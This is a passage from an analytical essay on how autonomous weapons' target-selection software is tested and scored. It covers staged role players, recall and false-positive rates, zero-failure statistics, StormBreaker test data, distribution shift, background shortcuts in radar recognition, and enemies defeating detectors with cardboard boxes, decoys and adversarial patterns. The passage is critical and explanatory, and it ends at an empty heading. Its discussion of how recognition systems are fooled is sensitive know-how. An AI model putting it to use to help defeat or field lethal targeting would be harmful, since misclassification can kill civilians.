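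Real strikes don't reliably show who was a soldier and who was a civilian, because the dead can be as hard to identify as a burnt-out vehicle. An article on US drone strikes in The Intercept (2014) quotes an official complaining about how his colleagues identified militants: "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are."

### The cases that are hardest to act

The law of war protects some people who look very much like those it allows soldiers to attack. A test should include such people, but they are hard to stage convincingly.

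A role player can raise his hands on cue to stage a surrender, but frightened soldiers may instead lie flat, wave a shirt or walk forward with a rifle still slung across their back. Gesture recognition works best with signals that have one correct form. In *UAV-GESTURE* (2019), ten people performed 13 standard aircraft-handling signals in front of a hovering drone, and software identified the signals with 91.9% accuracy. Ground crews designed those signals to be unmistakable, and nobody has designed such signals for surrender.

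A soldier too badly wounded to fight may look from above like one lying down to shoot. An actor can play him by lying still with fake blood on his jacket, but has to guess how a wounded man would behave. A man who is really wounded may crawl, or keep hold of his rifle because he is in shock.

The same man with the same rifle could play a farmer in the morning and an insurgent in the afternoon, and only the testers' notes would differ. *How Does a Terminator Know When to Not Terminate?* (Anderson, 2010) describes a Reaper drone pilot who faced this problem in 2007 after spotting four men on an Afghan hilltop. If they were Taliban, they were perfectly placed for an ambush, but their position did not prove that they were. If testers staged that scene, the software could not work out from the picture who the men were. It could at most recognise that it lacks the information and select nobody,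 so testers should include such scenes and count that as the correct response. If they instead give the farmer a straw hat, the case becomes solvable only because the costume reveals his role.

OFFSET's medics had a bar code, whereas a real medic may wear a red cross on an armband. The armband can be muddy, hidden by an arm or only a few pixels wide in an image, and real medics may carry weapons to defend themselves and their patients.

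A fleeing civilian runs much as a soldier does when running for cover. Role players run when someone tells them to, usually towards a place they have agreed on with the testers, whereas terrified people may freeze or turn back for a child. The testers cannot ethically frighten people that much to see how they behave.

### What staging does to behaviour

Actors behave less naturally when they have too much to remember. Corona and colleagues found that when they scripted each person's movements in detail, the actors concentrated on being in the right place at the right time and looked less natural. The team got better results by giving a card with times, places and activities to the leader of a squad of five to eight people, who then handed out the roles. This is the team's own judgement of its footage, but it points to a conflict in weapons testing between natural behaviour and the tight scripts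 testers want because they need to know where everyone was. GPS loggers ease this conflict by recording people's positions, so testers can script their movements less tightly.

The team also filmed unscripted periods, and sometimes had an actor do something threatening during them to record how uninstructed bystanders reacted. A weapons test could use this method for its civilians, within the limits of safety and consent.

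Actors who knew the scenario well behaved more realistically, according to Corona and colleagues. But with rehearsal, people also learn about the machine. When Marines tried out air and ground robots in another DARPA programme, "each run, they learned a bit more", an official told Army Times (2018). Those Marines were using the robots, but role players in front of a drone would learn too. By the tenth flight they would know where it comes from and that it is harmless, and may no longer look up. They may also try to beat it, as a group of Marines once did with a system meant to detect them.

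If all the fighters wear boots and everyone else wears sandals, the software can tell them apart by footwear alone, just as it can pick out a tank by position if the tank always leads the column. To prevent this, people can swap roles, clothes and props between runs, as *MEVA* did with its vehicles and props.

Staged scenes have the advantage of being repeatable. The *MEVA* crew could reset a short scenario in five to ten minutes and film four to eight versions in a day, varying the crowd or the traffic each time. They could also stage rare events often enough to count them, whereas a crew filming ordinary life might wait weeks for somebody to abandon a package. They then withheld 122 of the 144 labelled hours from the public. *An overview on the evaluated video retrieval tasks at TRECVID 2022* (2023) describes a competition that uses this footage to test every team's software on the same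 scenes, which no team has been able to train on.

This makes staged scenes a good way to compare two versions of a program, provided that the version that scores better has not just learned how actors hold replica rifles. Staged scenes are also good for finding faults. If an update starts to mistake minarets for gunmen in a village where the old version did not, the developers have found a fault to fix, even though the gunmen in the test were played by engineers.

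## How is target selection scored, and how many trials are enough?

Testers score target selection by checking, for each object that came into the weapon's view, whether it was a target and whether the software selected it. They use the results to calculate error rates, and the number of trials determines how much anyone can conclude from them. Twelve flights without a mistake don't rule out a high error rate, because a drone that chooses wrongly on one flight in five still has about a 7% chance of making no mistakes in twelve flights.

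### Matching the log to the ground truth

The weapon's log and the ground truth describe the same scene in different terms. On the imagined strip of grassland, the drone's log contains boxes on video frames, each with a label and a confidence score, and records which box the software has selected. The ground truth lists objects by their positions on the ground: a target vehicle on the track and a pickup beside the barn. Once the testers have matched the clocks, they can use the drone's position and camera direction to work out where each listed object should appear in the frame. Alternatively, somebody can draw the true boxes on the video by hand afterwards.

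The testers then pair the software's boxes with the true ones. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. Researchers commonly accept a pair at 0.5 or above.

This rule can penalise software for an error that hardly matters. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) ran publicly available detection software on new military footage from France and Norway. In some frames the true box included a vehicle's gun barrel, but the software drew its box around the hull alone. If a tank's hull, seen from above, fills a box 7 metres by 3.5, and a barrel pointing sideways stretches the true box to 7 metres by 7.5, the overlap is only 0.47, so the tank counts as undetected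 even though the software found it.

A selection test only needs to show which object the software chose, so the testers can accept a looser match. But in a tight convoy, a loose rule could pair one box with either of two vehicles. The testers could accept any match where no other object is close and have a person check the rest. They should set this rule before the first flight, because afterwards they may be tempted to decide doubtful cases in the drone's favour.

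The categories in the ground truth also limit what a score can measure. Liezenga and colleagues merged tanks, military trucks, cars and vans into one "vehicle" class to compare programs trained on civilian images. This was reasonable for testing whether the software could detect vehicles. But a program could get a perfect score without telling a T-72 from a family car, and the researchers acknowledge that a person would still have to judge the threat. No one could calculate a rate of wrongful selection from those scores, because the scoring has no category for vehicles the software should leave alone.

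### Four possible outcomes

Testers can treat each object that comes into view as one encounter, in which the software either selects the object or leaves it alone. Each encounter has four possible outcomes.

| Ground truth | The software selects it | The software does not select it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Correct selection | Missed target |
| Non-target | Wrongful selection | Correct refusal |

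The second flight over the grassland hit a target vehicle and therefore scores as a wrongful selection, while the third ended in the grass and scores as a correct one.

The drone can dive at only one vehicle, so when it picks one of the two carriers, it would be unfair to count the other as a missed target. The testers can avoid this by flying the drone unarmed and having the software log a separate decision for every object it passes, as if that object were the only one there.

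The soldier lying in the grass counts as a correct refusal because the drone did not select him, but it did not select him only because the software never detected him. It might well select him if he stood up. Testers should therefore record whether the software detected each non-target, and report refusals with and without detection separately.

If a target vehicle loses its radio link and stops behind a rise, it may never come into the camera's view, so the trial shouldn't be scored as a miss. Testers have to exclude such cases, but this also makes it easy for them to discard embarrassing results. It would be safer for someone independent of the developers to decide which encounters count, using only the ground truth and the camera's position, without knowing what the software chose.

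### Recall, false-positive rate and precision

Suppose the drone keeps flying until its log contains 100 encounters with targets and 100 with non-targets. It selects 95 of the targets and two of the non-targets. The testers can calculate three rates from this:

- Recall is the share of targets that the software selects: 95 out of 100, or 95%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of non-targets that it selects: two out of 100, or 2%.
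- Precision is the share of its selections that really are targets: 95 out of 97, or about 98%.

A commander who wants to stop a column of carriers needs high recall, while a farmer parked beside the track needs a low false-positive rate. Precision is the share of the drone's chosen targets that it was right to attack.

Manufacturers and journalists tend to give the hit rate, which is normally the share of attacks that strike what they were supposed to strike. It therefore measures steering as well as target selection. A hit rate of 50% could come from a drone that always chooses correctly but misses half the time, or from one that never misses but chooses the wrong object half the time. The first drone needs better steering, while the second is a danger to everyone nearby. The hit rate also leaves out targets the drone flew past and non-targets it correctly ignored, because neither led to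 an attack.

Developers can usually improve one of these rates by worsening another. If they require a higher confidence score before the drone selects anything, it will make fewer wrongful selections but miss more targets. Recall and the false-positive rate are therefore informative only when reported together and measured at the setting soldiers will use. Otherwise, a maker could quote the recall from a low confidence threshold and the false-positive rate from a high one.

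Researchers often avoid choosing a setting by reporting average precision, which summarises precision across all confidence scores. The best program that Liezenga and colleagues tested reached about 29% on this measure. None got above 10% on a stricter version for small objects (up to about 32 by 32 pixels) seen from the air. These programs had learned from civilian images, so software trained on tanks may do much better. Average precision is useful for ranking programs, but nobody can use it to work out how often a weapon with one fixed setting would select a pickup.

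### Why precision falls when targets are rare

Recall measures how often the software selects targets, and the false-positive rate measures how often it selects non-targets. Precision also depends on how many of each are in the scene, and a test range usually has far fewer non-targets than a battlefield or a town.

The same drone, with 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, will select an average of 9.5 targets and 0.2 non-targets on a range with ten of each. If the ten targets are spread among 1,000 non-targets, it will still select an average of 9.5 targets, but also an average of 20 non-targets.

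| | 10 targets, 10 non-targets | 10 targets, 1,000 non-targets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct selections | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Wrongful selections | 0.2 | 20 |
| Precision | 9.5 / 9.7 = 98% | 9.5 / 29.5 = 32% |

In the crowded scene, the same software makes about two wrongful selections for every correct one. To regain 98% precision there, it would need a false-positive rate of 0.02%, or one wrongful selection in 5,000 encounters.

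The 32% is not a forecast for any real place. Most of the 1,000 non-targets might be small cars that look nothing like a carrier, and the software might wrongly select far fewer than 2% of them. The 2% may also be too high because testers filled the range with unusually difficult non-targets, such as pickups under tarpaulins. But a town will contain objects that no tester thought of, and the software may wrongly select some of them much more often.

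A published precision figure therefore tells readers little unless they also know the mix of objects behind it. Recall and the false-positive rate are more useful, together with the counts that produced them. Anyone can then estimate the precision for a different mix by multiplying recall by the number of targets and the false-positive rate by the number of non-targets. It would help further to break the false-positive rate down by type of object, since a rate of 0% for hatchbacks and 10% for covered pickups could also average out at 2%.

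### What a clean record proves

In a crowded scene, even a very low false-positive rate matters, and a short test is unlikely to reveal it. If the drone makes no wrongful selections in *n* encounters with non-targets, its true rate could still be above zero, and statisticians can calculate how high it could be.

Call the true rate *p*. The chance that the drone gets through one encounter without an error is 1 − *p*. If the encounters are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chance of getting through all *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. As *p* rises, a clean record becomes less and less likely. By convention, testers usually stop believing in a value of *p* when it would produce the record they saw less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives is the one for which

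(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Beyond a few dozen trials, this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

| Trials without an error | Highest error rate still possible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Twelve clean trials thus don't rule out the possibility that the drone selects more than one in five non-targets. The true rate may be close to zero, but twelve trials are too few to tell a very good drone from a rather bad one. Demonstrating the 0.02% rate required for the crowded scene would take nearly 15,000 clean trials.

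An error-free record is also hard to get, even for a good system. Suppose the testers want to show an error rate below 1%, and the drone's true rate is 0.5%. The drone has only about a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without an error. With a true rate of 0.1%, its chance rises to 74%. If the testers decide in advance to allow one error, they need 473 trials instead of 299.

Testers need to decide this beforehand. If they plan 299 trials, see an error at number 250 and then carry on until the figures look acceptable, they are no longer working at 95% confidence. If they correct the software after the error, a strict count would start again from zero, because the first 250 trials tested the earlier version. Some of that evidence may still be relevant if the correction was small, though a change that makes the software ignore tarpaulins could also make it ignore camouflage nets.

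The calculation works for any kind of error, provided that *n* counts the chances to make that error. For wrongful selections, *n* is the number of encounters with non-targets.

### Why repeated passes count for less

Flying past one parked truck 299 times would be the quickest way to reach 299 encounters, but the later passes would mostly confirm what the testers already know about that truck. If the software recognises the truck as a non-target on the first pass, it will very likely do so on the second, because the paint, background and shadows have hardly changed.

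Statisticians describe this similarity with a correlation, *r*, between results from the same scene. When *r* is 0, each pass tells the testers as much as a pass over a completely new scene. When *r* is 1, every pass over a scene gives the same result, and only the first is worth anything. If the testers make *m* passes over each scene and *n* passes in total, then

effective number of trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

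For 300 passes over ten scenes, *m* is 30. If *r* is 0.3, the bottom of the fraction is 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7, and the 300 passes are equivalent to about 31 independent trials. If no errors occurred, the testers could rule out an error rate above 1% with 300 independent trials, but only a rate above about 9% with 31.

More passes over the same scenes would barely help. With *r* at 0.3, the effective number for ten scenes can never exceed about 33, however many times the drone flies. If the testers instead spread the 300 passes over 100 scenes, with three passes in each, the effective number rises to about 188. When money is short, it is usually better to move the vehicles and dress the role players differently than to fly over the same scene again.

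The formula is an approximation from survey research, where interviewing several people on the same street raises a similar problem. It assumes that every scene gets the same number of passes and that one value of *r* fits them all. It also describes the uncertainty of an average, so using its result in the zero-error calculation adds another approximation. In practice, the biggest difficulty is finding *r*. A test with no errors gives no information about *r* because every result is identical. Testers might instead estimate it from how much the software's confidence scores vary within and between scenes, or borrow a value from an earlier test in which errors occurred.

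Deciding what counts as a scene can be just as hard. Ten layouts that include the same pickup are not fully independent, because software that misjudges the pickup in one field may misjudge it in another.

Liezenga and colleagues had 3,316 frames, but these came from 80 videos. All 654 aerial frames came from 13 videos at one French site. If *r* were 0.3 between frames of the same video, those 654 frames would be equivalent to about 41 independent ones. The researchers point out that all the ground-level footage came from the Norwegian site, so they can't separate the effect of the aerial view from the effect of the French site.

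The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, recommends design of experiments in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). This is a statistical method for choosing which conditions to vary so that testers learn as much as possible from a limited number of trials. On the grassland, testers would change the tarpaulin, the light and the direction of approach in planned combinations. If the drone then made a mistake, they would have a reasonable chance of finding out which change had caused it.

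### What the StormBreaker tests counted

The published results for StormBreaker show how hard it can be to extract a selection score from a real programme. StormBreaker, officially the Small Diameter Bomb II, is an American 250-pound (113 kg) glide bomb that can hit moving vehicles in bad weather. A person designates the target, and the aircraft or somebody else can send the bomb updates on the target's position by radio during the flight. The bomb's seeker, which combines radar, infrared and laser sensors, then has to find the vehicle and identify it "if able", according to DOT&E's *Small Diameter Bomb Increment II*. Because a person picks the target, the bomb seems closer to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category than to its autonomous one. But other vehicles may be near the expected spot, and the seeker can classify a vehicle as wheeled or tracked.

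For the 2017 financial year, DOT&E's *SDB II* reported that the bomb engaged its target and correctly classified it as wheeled or tracked on 19 of 22 flights in its main attack mode. The other three flights "had failures", but DOT&E did not say whether the seeker had mislabelled the target. If all three were mislabellings, the error rate in the test was 14%, and the true rate could be as high as 32% at 95% confidence. If all three bombs failed before they could classify anything, the test had 19 classifications and no errors, and the true rate could be as high as 15% at the same confidence. Engineers were also correcting faults during the tests, so the 22 flights may not all have tested the same software.

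Even a perfect score at telling wheeled vehicles from tracked ones would not have shown that the system could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. A rocket launcher on a truck chassis and a school bus both have wheels, and a tank and a bulldozer both have tracks.

A series of 31 drops that ended in May 2018 came closer to testing selection. The testers degraded or denied GPS, had targets stop and start, and added more decoys and confusing objects to make classification harder. In the 2018 edition of *SDB II*, DOT&E counted 25 successes and six failures. It also listed six anomalies: a coding error, a cracked dome over the seeker, a problem with a target at sea and three problems with stationary targets. Some of these might have involved a wrong choice, but DOT&E did not report how many confusing objects the seeker selected or ignored. It repeated the previous year's figure of 19 out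 of 22, although crews had since dropped 13 more bombs in the series.

The main operational test followed, from June 2018 to May 2019. F-15E crews released 59 bombs, 43 of them in the main attack mode. Among the first 31 releases, seven bombs did not hit the intended target as planned. In two of those cases, the target was never in the seeker's view, because one bomb had the wrong encryption keys for its radio link and another received corrupted updates. A selection score should not count these as missed targets. (It should count them if the seeker found some other vehicle and chose that, which is a serious risk when a bomb goes to the wrong place.)

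Two bodies scored the test's 59 releases differently. A scoring board counted 45 bombs as reliable and 11 as failures, and excluded three releases as "no tests", which gives a reliability of 80%. In the 2019 edition of *SDB II*, DOT&E moved two of the failures into the "no test" group because those bombs had received faulty guidance from a controller's system that the military had not fielded. This raised the reliability to 83%. The decision seems fair, but it shows that reclassifying two flights can shift a result by three percentage points, even in a fairly large live test.

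Both bodies scored free-flight reliability, which is broadly whether the bomb works properly after release. DOT&E attributed three of the nine remaining failures to "algorithm/seeker problems". A wrongful selection, if there was one, is most likely among these three, but the description would also fit a seeker that lost track of the right vehicle. Readers therefore can't calculate recall, the false-positive rate or precision from the 59 releases. Further details are in a classified report from July 2020. DOT&E's public summary, *Small Diameter Bomb (SDB) II*, judges the test adequate for evaluating the bomb's effectiveness and concludes that the bomb performs well against moving targets "if it receives valid targeting data".

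When DOT&E assessed reliability partway through the operational test, 17 of 20 bombs had worked, or 85%. DOT&E called this an acceptable estimate but too little evidence to say with confidence that the bomb would meet its final requirement. The true figure could have been as low as 66%. The classification result, 19 out of 22, deserved similar caution because the sample was only slightly larger.

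There have been few live tests since. The Navy flew four F/A-18 missions with the bomb in the 2021 financial year. All four failed, at least three of them because of set-up errors, radio-link failures or faults in the aircraft's software. Two tests in 2024 succeeded, one against a stationary target and one against a moving target, according to DOT&E's *Small Diameter Bomb Increment II (SDB II)*. Taken alone, two successful trials are consistent with an error rate of up to 78%. But these tests were mainly meant to show that the bomb worked with a different aircraft, and the Navy could use the F-15E results for the remaining evidence. It declared the bomb ready for initial use on the F/A-18 in February 2026, as Southern Maryland News Net reported in *Navy Declares Initial Operational Capability for SDB II on Super Hornet* (2026).

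In the programme's largest set of runs, aircraft carried the seeker past targets more than 2,260 times without dropping anything, and engineers used the results to improve a simulation of the bomb. These runs came from only 20 rounds of testing. If each round were a single scene and *r* were 0.3, they would be equivalent to about 65 independent trials. That estimate is probably too low, because the rounds covered a wide variety of terrain and weather, and one round may have included many scenes.

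DOT&E reported that the seeker operated for 483 hours on these flights "without a single failure". This appears to mean that the equipment kept working, so the seeker could still have given any number of wrong labels. A count of correct and incorrect labels over the 2,260 runs would be much stronger evidence about classification than the 22 flights, but DOT&E's public reports on the runs don't include one.

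## What changes between the test range and the battlefield?

A weapon that selects targets well on a range may select badly in battle because the scene looks different, because its software relies on something found only on the range, or because the enemy has changed his behaviour. Engineers use the term distribution shift for any difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which soldiers use it. Developers can retrain the software on data from the field, which helps a good deal with snow or an unfamiliar vehicle but less with an enemy who is also learning.

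### The scene

Suppose an army takes the drone from the grassland to a war, with the same instructions to attack only armoured carriers inside a strip. The strip now includes half a village and a main road. It is raining, and smoke from a burning barn drifts across the strip. One carrier is behind a wall with only its turret showing. The crew of another have strapped logs to its sides, and a third is a later variant that was not available at the range. A fourth burned out the day before but still has the outline of a carrier. Traffic on the road includes tractors, buses and several pickups with tarpaulins.

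These changes cause different errors. The wall and the smoke make a carrier harder to detect, while the logs and the new turret make it harder to classify. The software may detect and classify the burnt-out carrier correctly, but selecting it would still waste a drone. The traffic lowers precision even if the software classifies each vehicle as accurately as it did on the range.

Researchers have measured losses of this kind since the 1990s, when the US military released a set of radar images called MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). An aircraft's radar recorded ten types of vehicle, including the T-72 and the BMP-2. The radar combines many echoes into a picture of the ground, in which a vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points. If the vehicle turns slightly, or the radar beam reaches it at a steeper or shallower angle, different surfaces reflect the beam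 back and the points move.

MSTAR tests come in two kinds. Under standard operating conditions, a program learns from radar images taken at a downward angle of 17 degrees, then identifies the same types of vehicle at 15 degrees on similar flat grassland. Recent programs get about 99% right. Under extended operating conditions, researchers change something that is likely to vary in the field. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists moving parts such as turrets, fitted equipment, partial cover, camouflage, and the radar's angle and resolution. Programs that do well under standard conditions often do worse under extended ones. The split was a good idea because it gives each change its own score, whereas a single average would hide how much the change reduced accuracy.

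Accuracy can fall sharply when the radar's angle differs from those used in training. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested this on a newer set of images, ATRNet-STAR, which shows 40 types of civilian vehicle. Programs trained at one angle named 83% to 89% of vehicles correctly at that angle. When the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, average accuracy was 57%. It fell to 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Guessing would have scored 2.5%. Adding training angles did not help when the total number of images stayed the same, which left fewer images from each angle.

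These figures are for radar and don't apply directly to a drone with a camera. But the camera's angle also changes during an attack, from shallow when the drone first detects a vehicle to steep at the end of the dive. A test that records only one of those views provides little evidence about the other.

Two studies from 2026 tried recognition software on ordinary images of military vehicles in difficult conditions. In one, a comparison by Liezenga and colleagues, even the best publicly available program scored poorly. Only the project's partners hold the footage, so none of the programs can have trained on it, which is hard to guarantee with public images. The footage includes snow, rain and vehicles half hidden by trees, but the size of the object in the image made an especially big difference. On a strict version of average precision, the best version of each program, before any further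 training, scored above 50% on large objects (at least 96 by 96 pixels) and below 8% on small ones. A drone that reliably finds carriers from 200 metres may therefore detect almost none of them from a kilometre.

The study has no comparable score for the same programs on military footage that resembles their training data, so it can't show how much of the poor result comes from distribution shift and how much from the difficulty of the footage itself.

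The other study comes closer to isolating one change. For *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026), the researchers trained a program on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. They then tested it on seven of those types, using 190 photographs without camouflage and 303 with foliage, netting or a special covering meant to work against several kinds of sensor. The program's score fell from 86.6 to 56.8 out of 100. (The score is mean average precision, which covers both naming the vehicle and drawing the box around it.)

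Most of the photographs are close-ups from the ground, in which the vehicles remain easy to see. The program's main difficulty was telling similar types apart. Some of these mistakes would matter much more than others, since the seven types include the Russian T-90 and the German Leopard 2. An army that operates Leopards would not mind if its drone mistook a T-90 for another enemy tank, but the score doesn't distinguish that from mistaking a Leopard for a T-90, which could lead the drone to attack its own side. The score also doesn't measure how often the program would wrongly select civilian vehicles, because none of the 15 types is civilian. The camouflaged vehicles appear in different photographs from the uncamouflaged ones, so differences in background and viewpoint may explain some of the fall in the score.

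Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a case from 2021 in which several conditions changed at once. An experimental program for recognising missiles had learned from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article, Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" with the new data.

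The 90% figure was the program's own confidence in its answers, though people sometimes retell the result as a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25%. The article gives no accuracy figure for the original conditions, only that the program had performed well in them. It also doesn't give the number of images, and nobody could tell from the result whether the sensor, the angle or the number of missiles contributed most to the drop in performance.

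Simpson rightly worried more about the gap between confidence and accuracy than about the low accuracy. When a well-calibrated program reports 90% confidence, it is right about nine times out of ten. Developers rely on this calibration when they set a confidence threshold below which a weapon must not select anything. If the threshold is 80%, and the program reports 90% for right and wrong answers alike, every wrong answer passes. The same problem defeats the instruction to select nobody when the picture is unclear, since the program can follow it only if it detects that the picture is unclear.

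Bad weather can also reduce accuracy sharply. Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding and ranking possible targets, correctly identified about 60% of objects overall, compared with 84% for human analysts, and fewer than 30% in conditions such as poor visibility. These are Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cited in 2026. The Air Force Times article doesn't include the analysts' accuracy in the same conditions, which presumably fell too. Maven has also had two years of development since the figures were published.

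### Shortcuts

Software can also do well on a test range by learning a shortcut, a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in one set of images but isn't reliably connected with it elsewhere. The most famous story of software doing this is probably untrue.

In a common version of the story, the US Army wanted a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. Researchers photographed woods with and without tanks and trained the network on half the pictures. It classified the other half perfectly, but did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The network had learned to recognise the weather, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty woods on sunny ones.

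*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay, collects decades of retellings that disagree widely on the details. In one, the network learned the time of day from the shadows. In another, one roll of film was darker, and in a third the task was to tell American tanks from Russian ones. None of them leads back to a primary source, and a 1992 version quoted in the blog post *Detecting Tanks* already calls the story a "legend". The essay suggests that the story grew out of a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s about real research on recognising tanks. Fredkin was speculating, and the researchers had chosen their images in a way that avoided the problem.

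The story is still useful for thinking about tests. The researchers in it held back half of their photographs for testing, but this did not help because both halves had the same weather. The Department of Defense's rule that test data must share no examples with the training data would not have exposed the fault either. The testers would have needed photographs of tanks in the sun, taken on another day.

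MSTAR provides a real and much better documented example. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, removing the vehicle and leaving only a thin frame of ground. A program trained and tested on these frames still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Another copy scored 98.5% when only the vehicle and the ground close to it were visible. The vehicle therefore contains enough information for a high score, but a program can achieve most of that score without it.

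Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, looked for the cause. All the MSTAR scenes are flat grassland, but grass reflects radar differently depending on how tall, thick and wet it is. They found that the contrast between vehicle and ground differed between vehicle types, and that these differences were the same in the training and test images. Programs could therefore use the ground to guess the type of vehicle.

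Li and colleagues measured how much eight programs relied on the ground around a vehicle. They divided each image into vehicle, shadow and ground, tried every combination of the three regions with noise in place of the missing ones, and averaged how much each region added to a program's score for the right answer. This average is called the Shapley value and comes from game theory. The ground's share ranged from 27% to 50%. When the researchers evened out the contrast, the ground contributed less, but the larger programs still used its texture.

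None of this lowers a score when a program is tested on the same ground it was trained on. Shaya therefore also trained a program on ATRNet-STAR images from two simple scenes and tested it on a factory, a town and woodland. It was right 96.8% of the time on new images from the training scenes but only 22.8% of the time in the other places. A copy given only a square around the vehicle was right 30.8% of the time in those places, so the background had contributed to the first program's errors.

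The shortcut accounts for only part of the fall. Hiding the background recovered eight of the 74 points lost. The rest may come from changes in how the vehicles reflect radar, or from the ground still visible inside the square, which filled about two-thirds of the square for a typical vehicle. A program previously trained on about 180,000 other radar images still scored only 16.8% in the new places, and in the MSTAR test it relied on the background even more than the first program did.

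On a weapons range, software can learn to rely on many cues that may be missing in battle. The China Lake truck has two antennas on its roof, which an enemy truck would probably lack. Remotely driven vehicles often follow the same tracks because the radio needs a clear line of sight, so software might learn to prefer whatever is on a worn track. For safety, role players keep away from moving target vehicles, but real soldiers walk beside their carriers and ride on top of them. Software that has never seen people close to an armoured vehicle might fail to recognise the vehicle or to detect the people.

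The small number of vehicles creates another shortcut. If a range owns two carriers, and one has a dented door and the other a patch of fresh paint, 300 flights may only teach the testers that the software recognises those two carriers. (A stand-in's resemblance to the real vehicle is a separate matter, since even two genuine carriers would cause this problem.)

There seems to be no public case of a weapon that learned to pick targets by their antennas, but published range tests rarely describe checks that would reveal one. On the grassland, a fairly simple check could be to fix dummy antennas to the civilian pickup, drive it along the worn track and park a target vehicle in the long grass. If the drone then picks vehicles by the antennas or the track, its earlier good results are very weak evidence that it can recognize targets.

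### An enemy who reacts

An enemy looks for conditions in which the weapon fails and creates them as often as possible, so a condition that made up 2% of the test flights could become the normal one within weeks. Natural conditions such as rain don't change in response to the weapon's weaknesses.

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, tells the best-known story about this in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). DARPA was developing a system to warn infantry squads of people approaching them in towns. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, Marines spent six days walking around in front of it so the software could learn what people look like. On the seventh day, they played a game that anyone could win by reaching and touching the robot undetected.

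Eight Marines tried to avoid detection, and the system detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind a fir tree he had stripped and held in front of him. "You could hear them giggling the whole time," Phil Root, a DARPA official, told Scharre. Scharre's book, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Marines use Metal Gear cardboard box trick to fool AI robot*, describes the tricks as "outside of the AI system's testing regime".

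Eight attempts are enough to show that this system had a serious weakness, though far too few to show that a system works. If the attempts had been independent, a system that missed fewer than 69% of such approaches would have had less than a 5% chance of missing all eight. Some of the Marines worked in pairs, so the attempts were not fully independent and the lower limit on the miss rate is less certain. The accounts also omit how often the system detected people who walked normally that day. This is a bigger gap in the evidence, because without that figure nobody can be sure how much of the failure came from the tricks.

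Scharre warned that the result did not represent what AI could do in 2023, and software has improved a great deal since. Testers can learn more from the six days than from the box. The Marines were acting out the developers' idea of how people move until someone gave them a reason to move differently. Role players in an ordinary test have no such reason, which adds to the other differences between acted and real behaviour.

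Limited field evidence supports this. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times, in the Maven article carried by Air Force Times, that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because "they are all still camouflaged". He gave no counts, and he may have meant detection, tracking or both. He also said that it works well in large offensives, where the targets are in the open. A range with carriers parked on grass resembles such an offensive much more than the front line that his company supplies. Aero Center leaves the final decision to strike with a human operator, partly to protect civilians.

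Hiding mostly causes missed targets, but an enemy can also cause wrongful selections by using decoys. Suppose the strip contains ten real carriers and 40 inflatable ones, and the drone selects 95% of the real ones and half of the inflatable ones. On average it selects 9.5 carriers and 20 decoys, for a precision of 32%. This is the same precision as in the earlier example with 1,000 ordinary non-targets, but the enemy needed only 40 decoys to produce it. Drones that strike decoys are wasted, and they may also kill people, because the enemy chooses where to put the decoys and might put them beside an occupied house.

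Realistic stand-ins can make software more likely to attack decoys. A plastic tank built for a test range is meant to look like a real tank, and so is one built to fool an enemy. Software trained to treat the plastic version as a target has, in effect, learned to attack decoys. A perfect score against plastic tanks in testing would suggest that the software will also attack similar decoys in battle.

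An enemy may also try to confuse the software itself. Researchers have shown that certain printed patterns can make image-recognition programs mislabel an object or fail to detect it. Like a weapon demonstration, a demonstration of such an attack may show one success from one well-chosen viewpoint. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) measured how well these attacks work when the camera moves, using computer reconstructions of 59 scenes from a collection of photographed objects and 28 driving scenes. Attacks that worked from the original viewpoint often failed outside a narrow range of angles and distances.

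The reconstructions seem fairly trustworthy. In seven real scenes, their predicted success rates showed 99.3% agreement with those of the physical attacks, compared with 93.5% for the usual method of pasting a flat pattern into pictures. The usual method was especially inaccurate close up and at a slant, where it could predict that an attack would often succeed when it almost never did.

This result is only partly reassuring when applied to weapons. A drone sees an object from many viewpoints as it approaches, so an attack that works from a few of them may have no effect, but it might also work at the moment the software selects a target. The study covered flat patterns in mostly static civilian scenes, so it can't show how often that would happen in battle. It does show that a test from one viewpoint is weak evidence about a weapon's resistance, whether or not the attack succeeds.

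### Retraining on data from the field

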